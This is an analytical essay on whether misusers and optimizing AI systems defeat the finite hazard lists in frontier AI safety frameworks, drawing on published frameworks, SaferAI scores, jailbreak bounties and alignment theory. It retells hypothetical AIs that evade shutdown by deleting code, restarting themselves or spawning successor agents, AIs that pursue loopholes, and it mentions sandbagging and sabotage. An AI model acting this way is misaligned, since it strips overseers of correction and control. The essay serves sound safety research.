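# Whether human misusers already put open-ended adversarial pressure on frontier safety frameworks

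## What safety frameworks list, and how a hazard gets on the list

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out which severe risks of its most capable models it tracks, and what it will do about them. OpenAI calls its framework the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic calls its own, first published in September 2023, the Responsible Scaling Policy. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, a larger group of companies committed to publishing frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for SaferAI, an organisation that rates developers' risk management, compares those of the twelve signatories that had published one by then: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Six other signatories, including Mistral AI, had not published one, and DeepSeek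 and Alibaba had never signed the commitment.

Each framework contains a hazard list, the set of dangers the developer has chosen to track. Most entries have a threshold, a level of capability at which the developer has said it will act. Nine of the twelve developers track only two to four broad areas.

### The lists of four developers

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means a system's ability to speed up AI research, including research on itself. OpenAI sets two thresholds in each. A model reaches "High" in biology when it meaningfully helps a novice, someone with only basic technical training, create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" when it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or could do the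 whole job itself with the right equipment. OpenAI will not release a High model until its safeguards (the measures that block, detect or limit a hazard) have reduced the risk enough. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI commits to halt further development until it has specified which safeguards would be adequate.

That last commitment came into play in August 2026, when OpenAI said that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI had paused two weeks of deployment-focused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and was still holding back its largest planned run, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* confirmed the designation, OpenAI's first at that level, and set out stronger safeguards for release, so the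 threshold delayed the model but did not stop it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework, but the September announcement still referred readers to the April 2025 version.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches one if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons with catastrophic potential, and the other if its help would let a well-resourced team develop a new weapon without recruiting one of the world's few leading specialists. A third covers misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, where a model with wide access could sabotage the people relying on it. The fourth covers automated research and development,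 which Anthropic currently assesses only in AI research. The policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, which are one of OpenAI's three categories.

Anthropic's promises have also changed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, recounts that the company's early policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Since the rewrite of February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations alone. It still commits to delaying development, but only if it has, or is about to have, a model past the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. In a securities filing of 10 November 2026, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators*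 (2026), Anthropic stated that it had met that threshold, based on what it expected of future models and not on what it had observed in current ones. Its own plan for this threshold is to carry out security research, log its internal AI development closely, run alignment tests, strengthen red teaming and publish risk reports with outside review.

Stelling and colleagues describe Google DeepMind's and Meta's lists as they stood in 2025. Google DeepMind's was the broadest of the twelve, the only one to cover all of cyberattack, CBRN weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation and machine-learning research. Meta instead started from catastrophic outcomes and described the scenarios that could produce each one, such as an AI that breaks into a fully patched corporate network and carries out the whole attack without human help.

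### How OpenAI admits a hazard

OpenAI is unusual in publishing its admission rules, which it says owe something to Meta's framework. A capability becomes a Tracked Category if it creates a risk that meets all of five criteria:

1. **Plausible.** It is possible to identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm.
2. **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
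3. **Severe.** There is a plausible threat model in which thousands of people die or suffer grave injury, or the damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. **Net new.** Nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of actor using the tools of 2021 or so, without frontier AI.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** The harm strikes at once, or becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

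Biology illustrates how the criteria fit together. In the pathway to harm, a novice makes a known biological agent with a model's expert advice and help with laboratory work. OpenAI can test whether a model gives that kind of help. It says the toll could reach the millions in the worst case, and that society would have few defences once such an agent existed. The High threshold itself includes the comparison with 2021, since it counts only the help a model adds to what a novice could have got from that year's tools.

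Capabilities that fall short can go on a waiting list of "Research Categories", for which OpenAI develops threat models and tests but does not apply the full set of thresholds. The five categories are long-range autonomy, sandbagging (underperforming on safety tests), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. Nuclear weapons are probably on this list because the risk is hard to measure, not because its severity is in doubt. OpenAI notes in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, that nuclear weapons development cannot be fully studied outside a classified setting.

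A hazard that fails any one test is left off the list. A fraud that takes a little money from each of a great many people may never be severe enough by OpenAI's definition, and a harm that builds up over years may be neither instantaneous nor beyond remedy. The plausibility criterion also excludes any danger that nobody has thought of, because someone must be able to describe the pathway before a hazard can qualify. OpenAI partly addresses this by reviewing its categories periodically and when it learns something significant, and by taking advice from outside experts.

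Developers can still prohibit uses that are not on the list. OpenAI says its other safety measures deal with many harms below the severity bar, and Anthropic handles lesser harms through its usage policy. Someone who uses a chatbot to run a romance scam breaks the developer's rules, but the scam is far less severe than the hazards on the list, so not every such case is evidence against the list.

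### What the law adds

A legislature or regulator can also put a hazard on a developer's list. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, which the statute defines. The state can fine developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. In the European Union, a developer can show compliance with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which requires it to give the EU AI Office a framework. The Code names four risks that every signatory must address (cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and calls for a structured process to identify others.

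OpenAI wrote its governance framework to meet both sets of rules and published it on 28 May 2026. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks, but the two documents list different hazards for the same models. The governance framework contains the Code's four categories, and its definition of severe harm includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a far lower bar than the Preparedness Framework's. It also includes manipulation, although OpenAI had removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, saying that it did not fit the criteria (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*). OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects monitoring after release to help more than testing before it.

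### How well developers look for risks they have not listed

SaferAI's study is the most detailed attempt to measure this. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A developer scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the practice, 10% if it barely acknowledged the practice, and 100% if it met the highest possible standard. The median score on risk identification was 16%. OpenAI scored highest with 32%, while Cohere, Naver and Microsoft scored 7%. A developer that copied the strongest provision any peer had adopted on each criterion would have scored 47%.

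Every developer scored between 0 and 10% on identifying previously unknown risks. Amazon and G42 indicated that red teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA said it might test for "emerging risks". None of the twelve described a process for discovering categories of harm, or routes to them, that it had not already identified. None scored above 10% on using red-teaming results to update its models of how harm could occur.

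Companies also rarely explained why they left a hazard out. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for documenting their reasons. Cohere did say that it excluded radiological and nuclear risks and self-replication because it considered the research on them methodologically immature. OpenAI and Meta published criteria for inclusion but did not show which criterion each excluded hazard failed.

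The scores measure published commitments, so a developer that searches hard for unknown risks without promising to gets no credit for it. Anthropic, for instance, described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 research paper, but the researchers could not tell from its framework whether the practice had continued. A developer can also score well for a written process that it runs badly or not at all. The scoring involves judgement, the benchmark is deliberately aspirational, and SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, which came third overall.

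The study is also partly out of date, because it scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which Anthropic rewrote in February 2026. Anthropic now commits to publishing its criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess, which is more relevant to the missing reasons for exclusion than to the search for unknown risks. The near-zero scores still show that, as of 2025, no major developer had publicly committed to looking for hazards outside its list.

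### Misusers, jailbreaks and red teams

Some hazards on these lists begin with the model, as when an AI system sabotages the company that runs it. Others begin with a misuser, a person or group that deliberately uses a model to cause harm or to do what its developer forbids. Developers sort misusers by skill and resources. Anthropic's range runs from someone with an undergraduate science degree to a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. A safeguard that stops the first may not stop the second. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether anyone can use an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer builds and on how the developer tests them.

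A jailbreak is an input or series of inputs that makes a model give help its safeguards should refuse. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and often add classifiers, separate models that screen inputs and outputs. In plans from 2024 that remain on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) describes four layers of protection: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower and more thorough monitoring afterwards, and a rapid-response procedure for patching newly discovered jailbreaks. It also planned to keep retraining the classifiers on what attackers came up with. A company that designs its defences this way expects jailbreaks to keep coming. In its current policy, Anthropic expects to keep meeting its standard on biological and chemical weapons but offers no guarantee against "continually adaptive attackers". Jailbreaks are ways of reaching the hazards on the list rather than entries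 on it, and one jailbreak may lead to several different harms.

In red teaming, a developer asks its own staff, outside specialists or the public to try to defeat a safeguard so that it can repair weaknesses before a misuser finds them. Anthropic runs a bug bounty that pays members of the public who report jailbreaks of concern, and hundreds of people have taken part. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company met its goal of having an internal method that could match or exceed all of those participants together at finding jailbreaks in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. The method is an automated system. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the closed environments where it trains and tests models.

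Most exercises of this sort start from a hazard the developer has already chosen. A bounty on biological-weapons jailbreaks can show that a classifier misses some attacks, but not that some other hazard needed a classifier and had none. Finding that kind of gap would take open-ended red teaming, and all twelve frameworks scored 10% or less on that practice.

Human misusers pick their own goals, and when something blocks them they can change method or switch to an easier target. Some people in AI safety argue that a capable AI pursuing a goal will defeat any finite hazard list, because it will search for whatever the list leaves out. If open-ended search is enough to defeat a list, human misusers should already be doing so to some extent, at least for the part of the lists that concerns misuse. The question is whether they are and, if not, whether that is because of the lists or because of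 the misusers' own limits.

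## The argument that an optimizer defeats any finite list

An optimizer is anything that searches its options for the one that best serves some goal. A chess program is an optimizer, and so, roughly, is a company whose accountants look for ways to pay less tax. The case against hazard lists begins with the point that an optimizer that loses one option will look for the best of those that remain.

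A hazard list contains only the finite number of dangers its writers thought of. A safeguard blocks one of the optimizer's options but leaves its goal in place, so a strong optimizer takes the best option left. Because nobody can foresee every option in a complicated world, that option will often be missing from the list, and it may do as much harm as the one it replaced. If the developer adds it to the list, the optimizer moves on to another.

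AI safety researchers developed most of this reasoning before safety frameworks existed, while thinking about how to give an AI a goal. Some of it applies to a developer's misuse policy better than the rest.

### Nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out the central idea in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on the reference website Arbital. He imagines programmers who have given an AI the goal of making people happy. At first the AI tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. As it grows more capable, it works out that it could give people heroin. The programmers notice and subtract 100 points from its score for any outcome in which it administers heroin, so it switches to cocaine. They penalise the other prohibited drugs, and it starts planning research into a new drug that isn't yet prohibited.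 When they penalise forcing any psychoactive drug on people, it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay humans to do it, then to run advertisements that persuade people to take heroin willingly. They penalise persuasion, and it goes back to helping with the rubbish. The problem seems solved until the AI becomes too capable for anyone to edit it against its will and notices that it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

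The AI in this story ranks its options by a score, and it doesn't need to like drugs or resent its programmers. Option X scores highest. When the programmers add a penalty, P, that covers X, every option outside P keeps its old score. Options that resemble X tend to share whatever made X score well, so the new winner is likely to be some X′ just outside P.

Yudkowsky expects this to happen only under certain conditions. The AI must choose actions by their results, so that if one route to its goal is blocked, it looks for others. The domain must also be too rich for anyone to describe all the options close to a blocked one. In noughts and crosses, a programmer can check every square and confirm that a ban on the centre has no loophole. Finally, the programmers must lack an exact definition of what they want. Chess has too many positions for anyone to list the good moves, but programmers don't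 have to keep patching a chess program forever, because checkmate has an exact definition.

The claim that an optimizer defeats any finite list is too strong. A finite list can be complete if the space of possibilities is small enough to check, or if its writers can define the bad outcome exactly and recognise it reliably. The argument concerns lists of dangers in the open world, where neither is usually possible.

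Yudkowsky also thinks that people sometimes behave this way. When they expect no penalty for obeying the letter of a law while defeating its purpose, banning a profitable practice often leads them to adopt a nearly identical one that the ban doesn't cover. He considers law-abiding humans a poor analogy for a mathematical algorithm, but takes their behaviour as a sign that the reasoning applies in practice. The reasoning fits a human misuser better than the AI he describes in one respect, because each penalty his programmers add changes part of the AI's goal, whereas a chatbot's refusal to write a phishing email doesn't change the fraudster's wish for money.

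A companion entry, Arbital's *Patch resistance*, describes programmers who want their AI to have a working shutdown button. The AI deletes the shutdown code because it can achieve more of its goal if it keeps running. They penalise deletion, so it writes a function that restarts it after each shutdown. They penalise running after a shutdown, so it builds a second agent to carry on the work while it is technically off. Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid being turned off, and none of the patches removes that reason. A patch-resistant problem may still have a solution, according to the entry, but a simple fix is unlikely to be it. A system patched until it works at one level of capability will probably fail at a much higher one. Yudkowsky prefers to list the strategies that people have approved, rather than the forbidden ones, and limit the AI to those.

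### Eurisko and the fleet tournament

Something close to this happened to the organisers of a game in the early 1980s. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, had built Eurisko, a program meant to discover new concepts and rules of thumb. He entered it in a tournament of the game Traveller, in which players design fleets of warships under a long set of published rules and then fight each other. Lenat explains in *EURISKO* that each ship had about 50 design parameters with roughly ten values apiece, which makes something like 10⁵⁰ possible designs. The game's designers had modelled the problem on a computer and concluded that the best fleet would have about 20 enormous ships, and most entrants brought something similar. Eurisko won the 1981 tournament with a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with a great many small missiles. It had arrived at this design by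 running simulated battles and using the results to improve its fleet.

Some of Eurisko's advantages came from details of the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough people to run the ship. Its fleet also included one tiny, agile ship that ordinary weapons could not hit. A losing player could leave that ship in front, withdraw all the others for repairs and in effect restart the battle.

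The tournament directors banned the repair of damaged ships and slowed a manoeuvre in which damaged warships swapped places with reserves. Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, reports that these rule changes created more loopholes than they closed. One new loophole was a ship that sank itself when damaged, so that it would not slow the rest of the fleet. Eurisko won again in 1982 with a fleet made up mostly of very fast ships with no armour. The new rules had made many of its best designs illegal or useless, but its general lessons about the game still held, such as a preference for designs just short of the extreme.

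Eurisko won with help from Lenat, who went through its results after about every 12 hours of machine time and threw out the rules of thumb he thought were wrong. He gave himself about 60% of the credit and the program 40%, and he believed that neither could have won without the other. The tournament is therefore weak evidence about what a program does by itself, but it is closer to the case of a misuser working with a capable tool. A milder version of Eurisko's fleet came second in 1981, so at least one rival had found some of the same design ideas. A developer also has more reason than a tournament director to look for gaps before anyone uses them, since the directors risked little more than embarrassment.

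### What the mathematics supports

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an AI whose goal includes only some of the features people value, in a world where all the features compete for limited resources. In the paper's example, a system that recommends online content affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but its goal includes only the first two because they are easier to measure. The system can always score slightly higher by taking resources from a feature its goal omits. If this process converges, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible level.

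They then prove when this must become disastrous. If the unmentioned features can fall far enough, enough optimization of any incomplete goal in their model will push people's welfare below any given level. This holds exactly when the achievable states that keep people above a given level of welfare form a closed and bounded set, so that an endless gain in one feature cannot make up for an endless loss in another.

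Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, ask how much error in an AI's values is tolerable. In their simplest model, the world has a finite number of states and people give each one a value between 0 and 1. If people consider no state perfect, a single mistake can be catastrophic. They illustrate this with a railway junction that has two switches and four possible settings. The AI agrees with people about three of the settings but gives the highest value to the fourth, in which the trains crash. More error is tolerable when people consider more states perfect, because to cause a catastrophe the AI would have to misjudge every perfect state and overvalue the worst one. If nine of 100 states are perfect, it would have to disagree with people about at least ten.

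These theorems show what could happen, but not how likely it is. Cross and colleagues prove that some catastrophic set of values would pass the developers' test, but not that training would produce it. Both papers also study the AI's own goal, whereas a hazard list only tells a developer what to guard against. The same mechanism still applies to hazard lists, because pressure on the things people mention can damage the things they leave out.

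Both papers also describe ways to limit the damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can benefit overall if they regularly revise the AI's goal, even under pessimistic assumptions about how the AI behaves between revisions. This is somewhat reassuring for developers who revise their lists, but only if they do so quickly enough. Cross and colleagues favour limiting how hard the AI optimizes, for example by having it choose from a top fraction of its possible actions instead of always taking the best one. Many human misusers probably work under a similar limit already, since a fraudster with a profitable scheme has little need to find the best one.

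### MIRI's case against the frameworks

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer of MIRI, applies this reasoning to safety frameworks. The paper gives their own views, not those of MIRI as a whole. They reviewed OpenAI's December 2023 framework and early 2025 versions from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic have since rewritten theirs. The three writers compare a developer to someone crossing a minefield, who has to avoid detectable mines, get better at detecting mines, and avoid mines that cannot yet be detected. They found that most of the frameworks attempted the first task and almost none attempted the last.

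Meta, like OpenAI today, would track a danger only if its staff could identify a causal pathway to the harm. Collman and colleagues point out that failing to find a pathway is only some evidence that none exists. A developer that leaves out every danger for which it can't identify a pathway treats its failure to imagine one as if it showed that none exists.

They also doubt that a developer can work out the minimum abilities a model would need to cause a given harm, as Google DeepMind proposed to do. Several different abilities might each be enough to create an engineered pathogen, such as deep practical knowledge of biology, the ability to learn any skill needed, or great skill at planning and delegating. A test for biological knowledge could miss the other two. Abilities also tend to improve together, so a model that crosses a threshold on the list may have crossed another that isn't listed.

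Collman and colleagues want developers to assume, as mature industries do, that they have missed something important. A developer could start by publishing an estimate, even a guess, of the chance of catastrophe through pathways it has not anticipated. This recommendation doesn't depend on their own view that extinction-level disaster is very likely, and it fits the near-zero scores that SaferAI gave the frameworks for identifying unknown risks. But Collman and colleagues don't give a case in which a severe harm came through a gap in one of these lists.

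Proponents of this argument claim that a defense covering 99% of threats may succeed only 1% of the time against a system strongly optimized to exploit edge cases. How often the defense succeeds depends on how the attacker chooses its attacks.

### A toy example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 100 pathways (sequences of steps) to serious harm. A developer has listed 90 of them and put a guard on each that stops 95% of attempts. The other ten are unguarded because nobody has thought of them, so any attempt on those succeeds.

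An attacker who picks a pathway at random has a 90% chance of meeting a guard and then a 5% chance of getting past it, which adds 4.5% to the chance of success. The 10% chance of picking an unguarded pathway brings the total to 14.5%. The chance of failing 20 independent attempts is therefore 0.855²⁰, or about 4%. An attacker who tries 20 times has about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who already knows where the gaps are needs only one attempt.

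| Pathways listed and guarded | One random attempt | 20 random attempts | One attempt by someone who knows the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 90 of 100 | 14.5% | 96% | 100% |
| 95 of 100 | 9.75% | 87% | 100% |
| 99 of 100 | 5.95% | 71% | 100% |
| 100 of 100 | 5% | 64% | 5% |

An incomplete list helps against an attacker who gets one random try, because it cuts the chance of success from certainty to about one in seven. Both incomplete and complete lists help much less against a persistent attacker. Even when every pathway has a safeguard, each safeguard lets one attempt in 20 through, so an attacker who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Some of what looks like the failure of a list may therefore be the failure of its safeguards.

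The developer partly controls how many attempts an attacker gets. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that failure has no consequences, but a developer can close an account or fix a weakness after a failed attack. If each failure carried a one-in-five chance of losing access permanently, the random attacker facing 90 guards would succeed about 46% of the time, however many attempts they had planned. However, real attackers learn from their failures and tell one another what works.

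Knowledge of the gaps matters more than anything else in the table. Even if the developer found and guarded nine of the ten missing pathways, an attacker who knew the gaps could still use the tenth. The claim about 99% coverage holds for this attacker, but a random attacker facing the same 99 guards has about a 94% chance of failing on each attempt. A published framework reveals which kinds of harm a developer tracks, but an attacker who reads it still has to discover which pathways the safeguards miss.

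The table also assumes that every attacker can use every pathway, which no human can. Someone without a laboratory gains nothing from an unguarded pathway that needs one. An attacker who can use only five of the 100 pathways, chosen at random, has a 58% chance of reaching none of the ten gaps. For an attacker who can use 50, that chance is below 0.1%. Access to more pathways therefore helps an attacker even without a cleverer search. A model that runs inside a developer's own systems might have pathways that no outsider has.

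### Replies to the argument

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether each patch has to block only one thing. He imagined a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its owners forbid it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one. They forbid that too, and it breaks a red one. Armstrong suggested giving the robot these patches as examples from which to infer the general rule against breaking vases. He hoped that an AI could eventually infer restrictions far from any of its examples. The robot needs some of this ability even to obey the first patch, because it has to recognise a white vase in any room and any light. Armstrong left open whether the method would work, and he worried, among other things, that the AI would learn to manipulate the people issuing the patches.

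Yudkowsky answers in his entry that human values have too many independent parts for a set of labelled examples to pin down, so he thinks an AI that has learned from them will still find bad options that resemble none of the examples. How far this applies to misuse is an empirical question, because developers now rely on learned patches, such as classifiers trained on dangerous requests, which can catch wordings that were not in their training data. Armstrong, however, wanted the robot itself to understand the point of the rule and stop looking for ways around it. When a developer trains a classifier, only the defence learns the general rule, and the misuser goes on searching.

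Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied to Yudkowsky that nobody is likely to build an AI that maximises something subject to a list of exceptions, because the design looks obviously doomed. Yudkowsky thought their disagreement might come down to whether advanced AI systems will take the maximum of anything over a rich set of options, which he expected they would. If Christiano is right, the argument is much weaker for AI systems that pursue their own goals, but human misusers have goals whatever design the developer chooses.

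A developer might also avoid the problem by listing outcomes instead of pathways. An entry such as "mass deaths from a biological weapon" covers every way of causing those deaths, including ways nobody has imagined. Meta's framework starts from outcomes largely for this reason. Collman and colleagues answer that a developer can list the outcomes and still miss some of the pathways to each. They are right about safeguards, which have to act on something that happens before the deaths, such as a request or a pattern of use. A classifier that looks for familiar steps will miss unfamiliar ones even if the outcome is on the list. But listing outcomes does answer the claim that the list itself must be incomplete. A short list of broad outcomes could cover almost everything that matters, though most of the work of finding and blocking the pathways would remain.

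The argument's weakest assumption is probably that the next option will be about as harmful as the blocked one. Yudkowsky's story works so well because heroin has many near-substitutes. Fraudsters likewise have many ways to take money from strangers. Someone who wants to kill thousands of people has fewer options, and some of them require materials and skills that are hard to get with or without a chatbot. An incomplete list can still be effective if it blocks the easiest pathway and the next is ten times harder, because the misuser may give up or settle for something much less destructive.

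### Four predictions about human misuse

If the argument is sound and human misusers exert the kind of pressure it describes, new attack techniques should keep appearing after developers patch the old ones, because misusers still have the same goal and there are many variations in a rich domain on whatever worked before. The prediction would fail if each patch took longer to defeat than the last until attackers stopped finding anything. If the prediction held, that would be little evidence about hazard lists, because imperfect safeguards would lead to a steady supply of new jailbreaks whatever the list contained. In the toy example, persistent attackers get past even a complete list.

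If the argument applies to human misusers, we would also expect those who meet a safeguard to move to something unguarded, such as another developer's model, an ordinary tool, or a different kind of harm. If most of them give up or keep attacking the same safeguard, human pressure is less open-ended than the argument requires. This is difficult to check because a developer can see an account stop being used without learning where its owner went.

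The harms that attackers manage to cause should come disproportionately from outside the list. In the toy example, only 10% of pathways are unlisted, but they account for 69% of a random attacker's successes. If the guards stopped 99% of attempts on listed pathways instead of 95%, the unlisted share would rise to 92%, so better safeguards should make the gaps easier to see. The comparison must include only harms severe enough to belong on the list. Developers deliberately leave most scams off, so counting them would confirm the prediction however good the list was.

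Finally, each addition to the list should sooner or later be followed by another severe harm that the new list also lacks, much as the Traveller directors' new rules produced new loopholes. If misuse continued for a long time but severe harms stopped appearing outside the list, that would count against this prediction. Even one severe harm from outside a list would show that the list was incomplete. The first frameworks date only from 2023, so a few years without such a harm would be weak evidence that a list was complete.

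## What it means for a hazard list to fail

Two of these predictions concern severe harms from outside the list, and checking them requires deciding what "outside" means. Suppose a criminal uses a model to produce a known pathogen by a new laboratory method. The method may not appear in any developer's documents, but OpenAI has tracked biological weapons as a hazard since 2023. Whether the list failed depends on how specifically we describe the event.

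### Category, pathway and technique

A hazard list can omit harm categories, pathways or attack techniques. A harm category is a broad kind of damage, such as harm from biological weapons or cyberattacks. A pathway is one sequence of steps to that harm, such as a novice making a known agent with a model's help. An attack technique is a particular method used along a pathway, and jailbreaks are the best-known techniques.

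An adversary can keep inventing new techniques without causing any kind of harm that the hazard list omits. If jailbreakers find a thousand ways to get the same advice about the same pathogen, the developer has a serious problem, but one that is already on its list. Conversely, someone might use one plainly worded request to cause a kind of damage that no developer had considered, because nobody had trained the model to refuse it.

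Pathways are harder for outsiders to check than categories. When a model reaches one of its thresholds, OpenAI identifies the plausible ways the harm could come about, chooses safeguards for each, and decides how well each safeguard has to work. It records this in a Safeguards Report, which it may summarise or redact before making it public. OpenAI's three categories are public, but outsiders may not know which pathways it has considered within them.

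Some entries cover methods that the list doesn't specify. OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity covers a model that can devise and carry out new strategies against well-defended targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI's staff don't need to know the strategy in advance to test whether a model can devise one.

### List failure and safeguard failure

A list failure occurs when a harm falls under a category or follows a pathway missing from the list. A safeguard failure occurs when a listed harm gets past the measure meant to stop it. A developer can fix a list failure by adding an entry, but that won't fix a safeguard that doesn't work.

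Other industries already distinguish a gap in the hazard list from a failed control. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that risk managers commonly keep a register of identified risks and document the controls on them, and that the standards they follow require them to allow for controls failing. For frontier AI, the paper finds very little evidence on how well controls work, because many are recent and some have no sustained record of use. A count of misuse incidents therefore can't show by itself that the list was at fault.

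### When a hazard counts as listed

Someone defending a list could object that no harm falls outside it, because if the categories are broad enough, every harm will fit into one of them once it has happened. For example, a list whose only entry was "serious harm caused with AI" would be complete.

OpenAI's documents show how easily this could happen. A gang might, for example, use a model to trick a power company's staff into handing over their passwords, and then cause a long blackout. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), tests of deception and social engineering (manipulating people into giving away access or information) belonged to a category called persuasion, which OpenAI has since removed. In the 2025 version, social engineering comes up under long-range autonomy, which is only a Research Category. After the blackout, OpenAI could quote these documents to argue that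 its cybersecurity category had covered the attack all along, and a critic could quote them to reply that the decisive step was persuasion, which OpenAI had dropped.

A hazard counts as listed only if the list led someone to test for it or guard against it beforehand. This rule settles most disputes about whether a hazard was listed. If OpenAI's cybersecurity work had included testing how well its model could deceive employees, or if OpenAI had set up monitoring for such attacks, the blackout would be a safeguard failure. Otherwise, it would be a list failure, even if OpenAI later found a heading for it.

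The test or safeguard must be able to catch the harm when it works as intended, but it doesn't have to anticipate every detail. A classifier for biological-weapons requests is meant to catch wordings that nobody has tried yet, so a new jailbreak isn't an unlisted hazard merely because it is new. Otherwise, critics could call every surprise a list failure.

Under this rule, a hazard that a developer names but does nothing about counts as unlisted. That seems fair, because a misuser meets no more resistance than if the developer had never named it. A short list of broad outcomes might seem to cover almost everything, but under this rule it covers only what someone's tests or safeguards could have caught. The evidence has to date from before the harm, and developers don't publish all their tests, so some cases will remain undecided.

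### Omission by ignorance and by choice

A hazard may be missing from a list because nobody thought of it, or because the developer considered it and left it out as not severe enough or too hard to measure. The optimizer argument is that nobody can foresee every option in a complicated world. A harm that the developer foresaw and left out is not evidence for that argument, though it may be evidence of bad judgement.

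A misuser has little reason to care whether a hazard is missing from the list because the developer chose to leave it out or because nobody thought of it. If anything, a published decision to leave something out saves misusers the trouble of searching for the gap. A severe harm that came through a deliberate omission would therefore support one part of the argument, that pressure shifts to whatever is unguarded. But the developer could have closed that gap by deciding differently, which it can't do for a hazard nobody has imagined.

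Some ignorance is also avoidable. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically work through how people might misuse their systems. Ready-made catalogues of AI risks can reduce blind spots, but Ziosi and colleagues repeat Koessler and Schuett's warning that such catalogues can make a list look more complete than it is. Databases of past incidents often depend on voluntary reports and may over-represent incidents that attracted public attention. They also can't include unprecedented events, and Ziosi and colleagues treat identifying such events as an unsolved problem.

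In 2023 OpenAI called its hazard list "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to keep searching for "unknown unknowns", partly by monitoring the misuse it observed. The 2025 version of its framework doesn't include this search among its main elements and relies on reviews of the categories instead. thezvi objected that OpenAI would now revise the framework only after an unknown danger became known, whereas the old version treated unknown dangers as a threat in their own right. He considers a defense "doomed" if it covers only moves that one can lay out in detail.

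Outsiders can find it difficult to tell whether a developer left a hazard out through ignorance or by choice, since few developers document their reasons. OpenAI, however, published both its original entry on persuasion and an explanation for removing it.

### How OpenAI dropped persuasion

In 2023, persuasion was one of OpenAI's four tracked categories, alongside cybersecurity, CBRN weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI defined it as the risk of a model's output convincing people to change their beliefs or act on them. Strong persuasion usually takes a lot of human effort, such as a one-to-one conversation with a voter or a polished podcast, and much of the concern was that a model could produce persuasive content up to its own level of skill at almost no cost.

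A model reached Medium if it was about as persuasive as typical human writing or conversation. OpenAI compared this to hiring a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce, which would be useful to scammers and political campaigns. A High model could match someone capable of changing a country's politics, and a Critical one could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI said it would release only models that, with safeguards in place, scored Medium or below, so a High score in persuasion alone could have stopped a launch.

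OpenAI removed the persuasion category on 15 April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the company would now handle persuasion through its Model Spec (rules for how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as influence operations. In the framework itself, OpenAI added that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, citing its support for technical standards and state laws that help people trace where AI-generated content came from.

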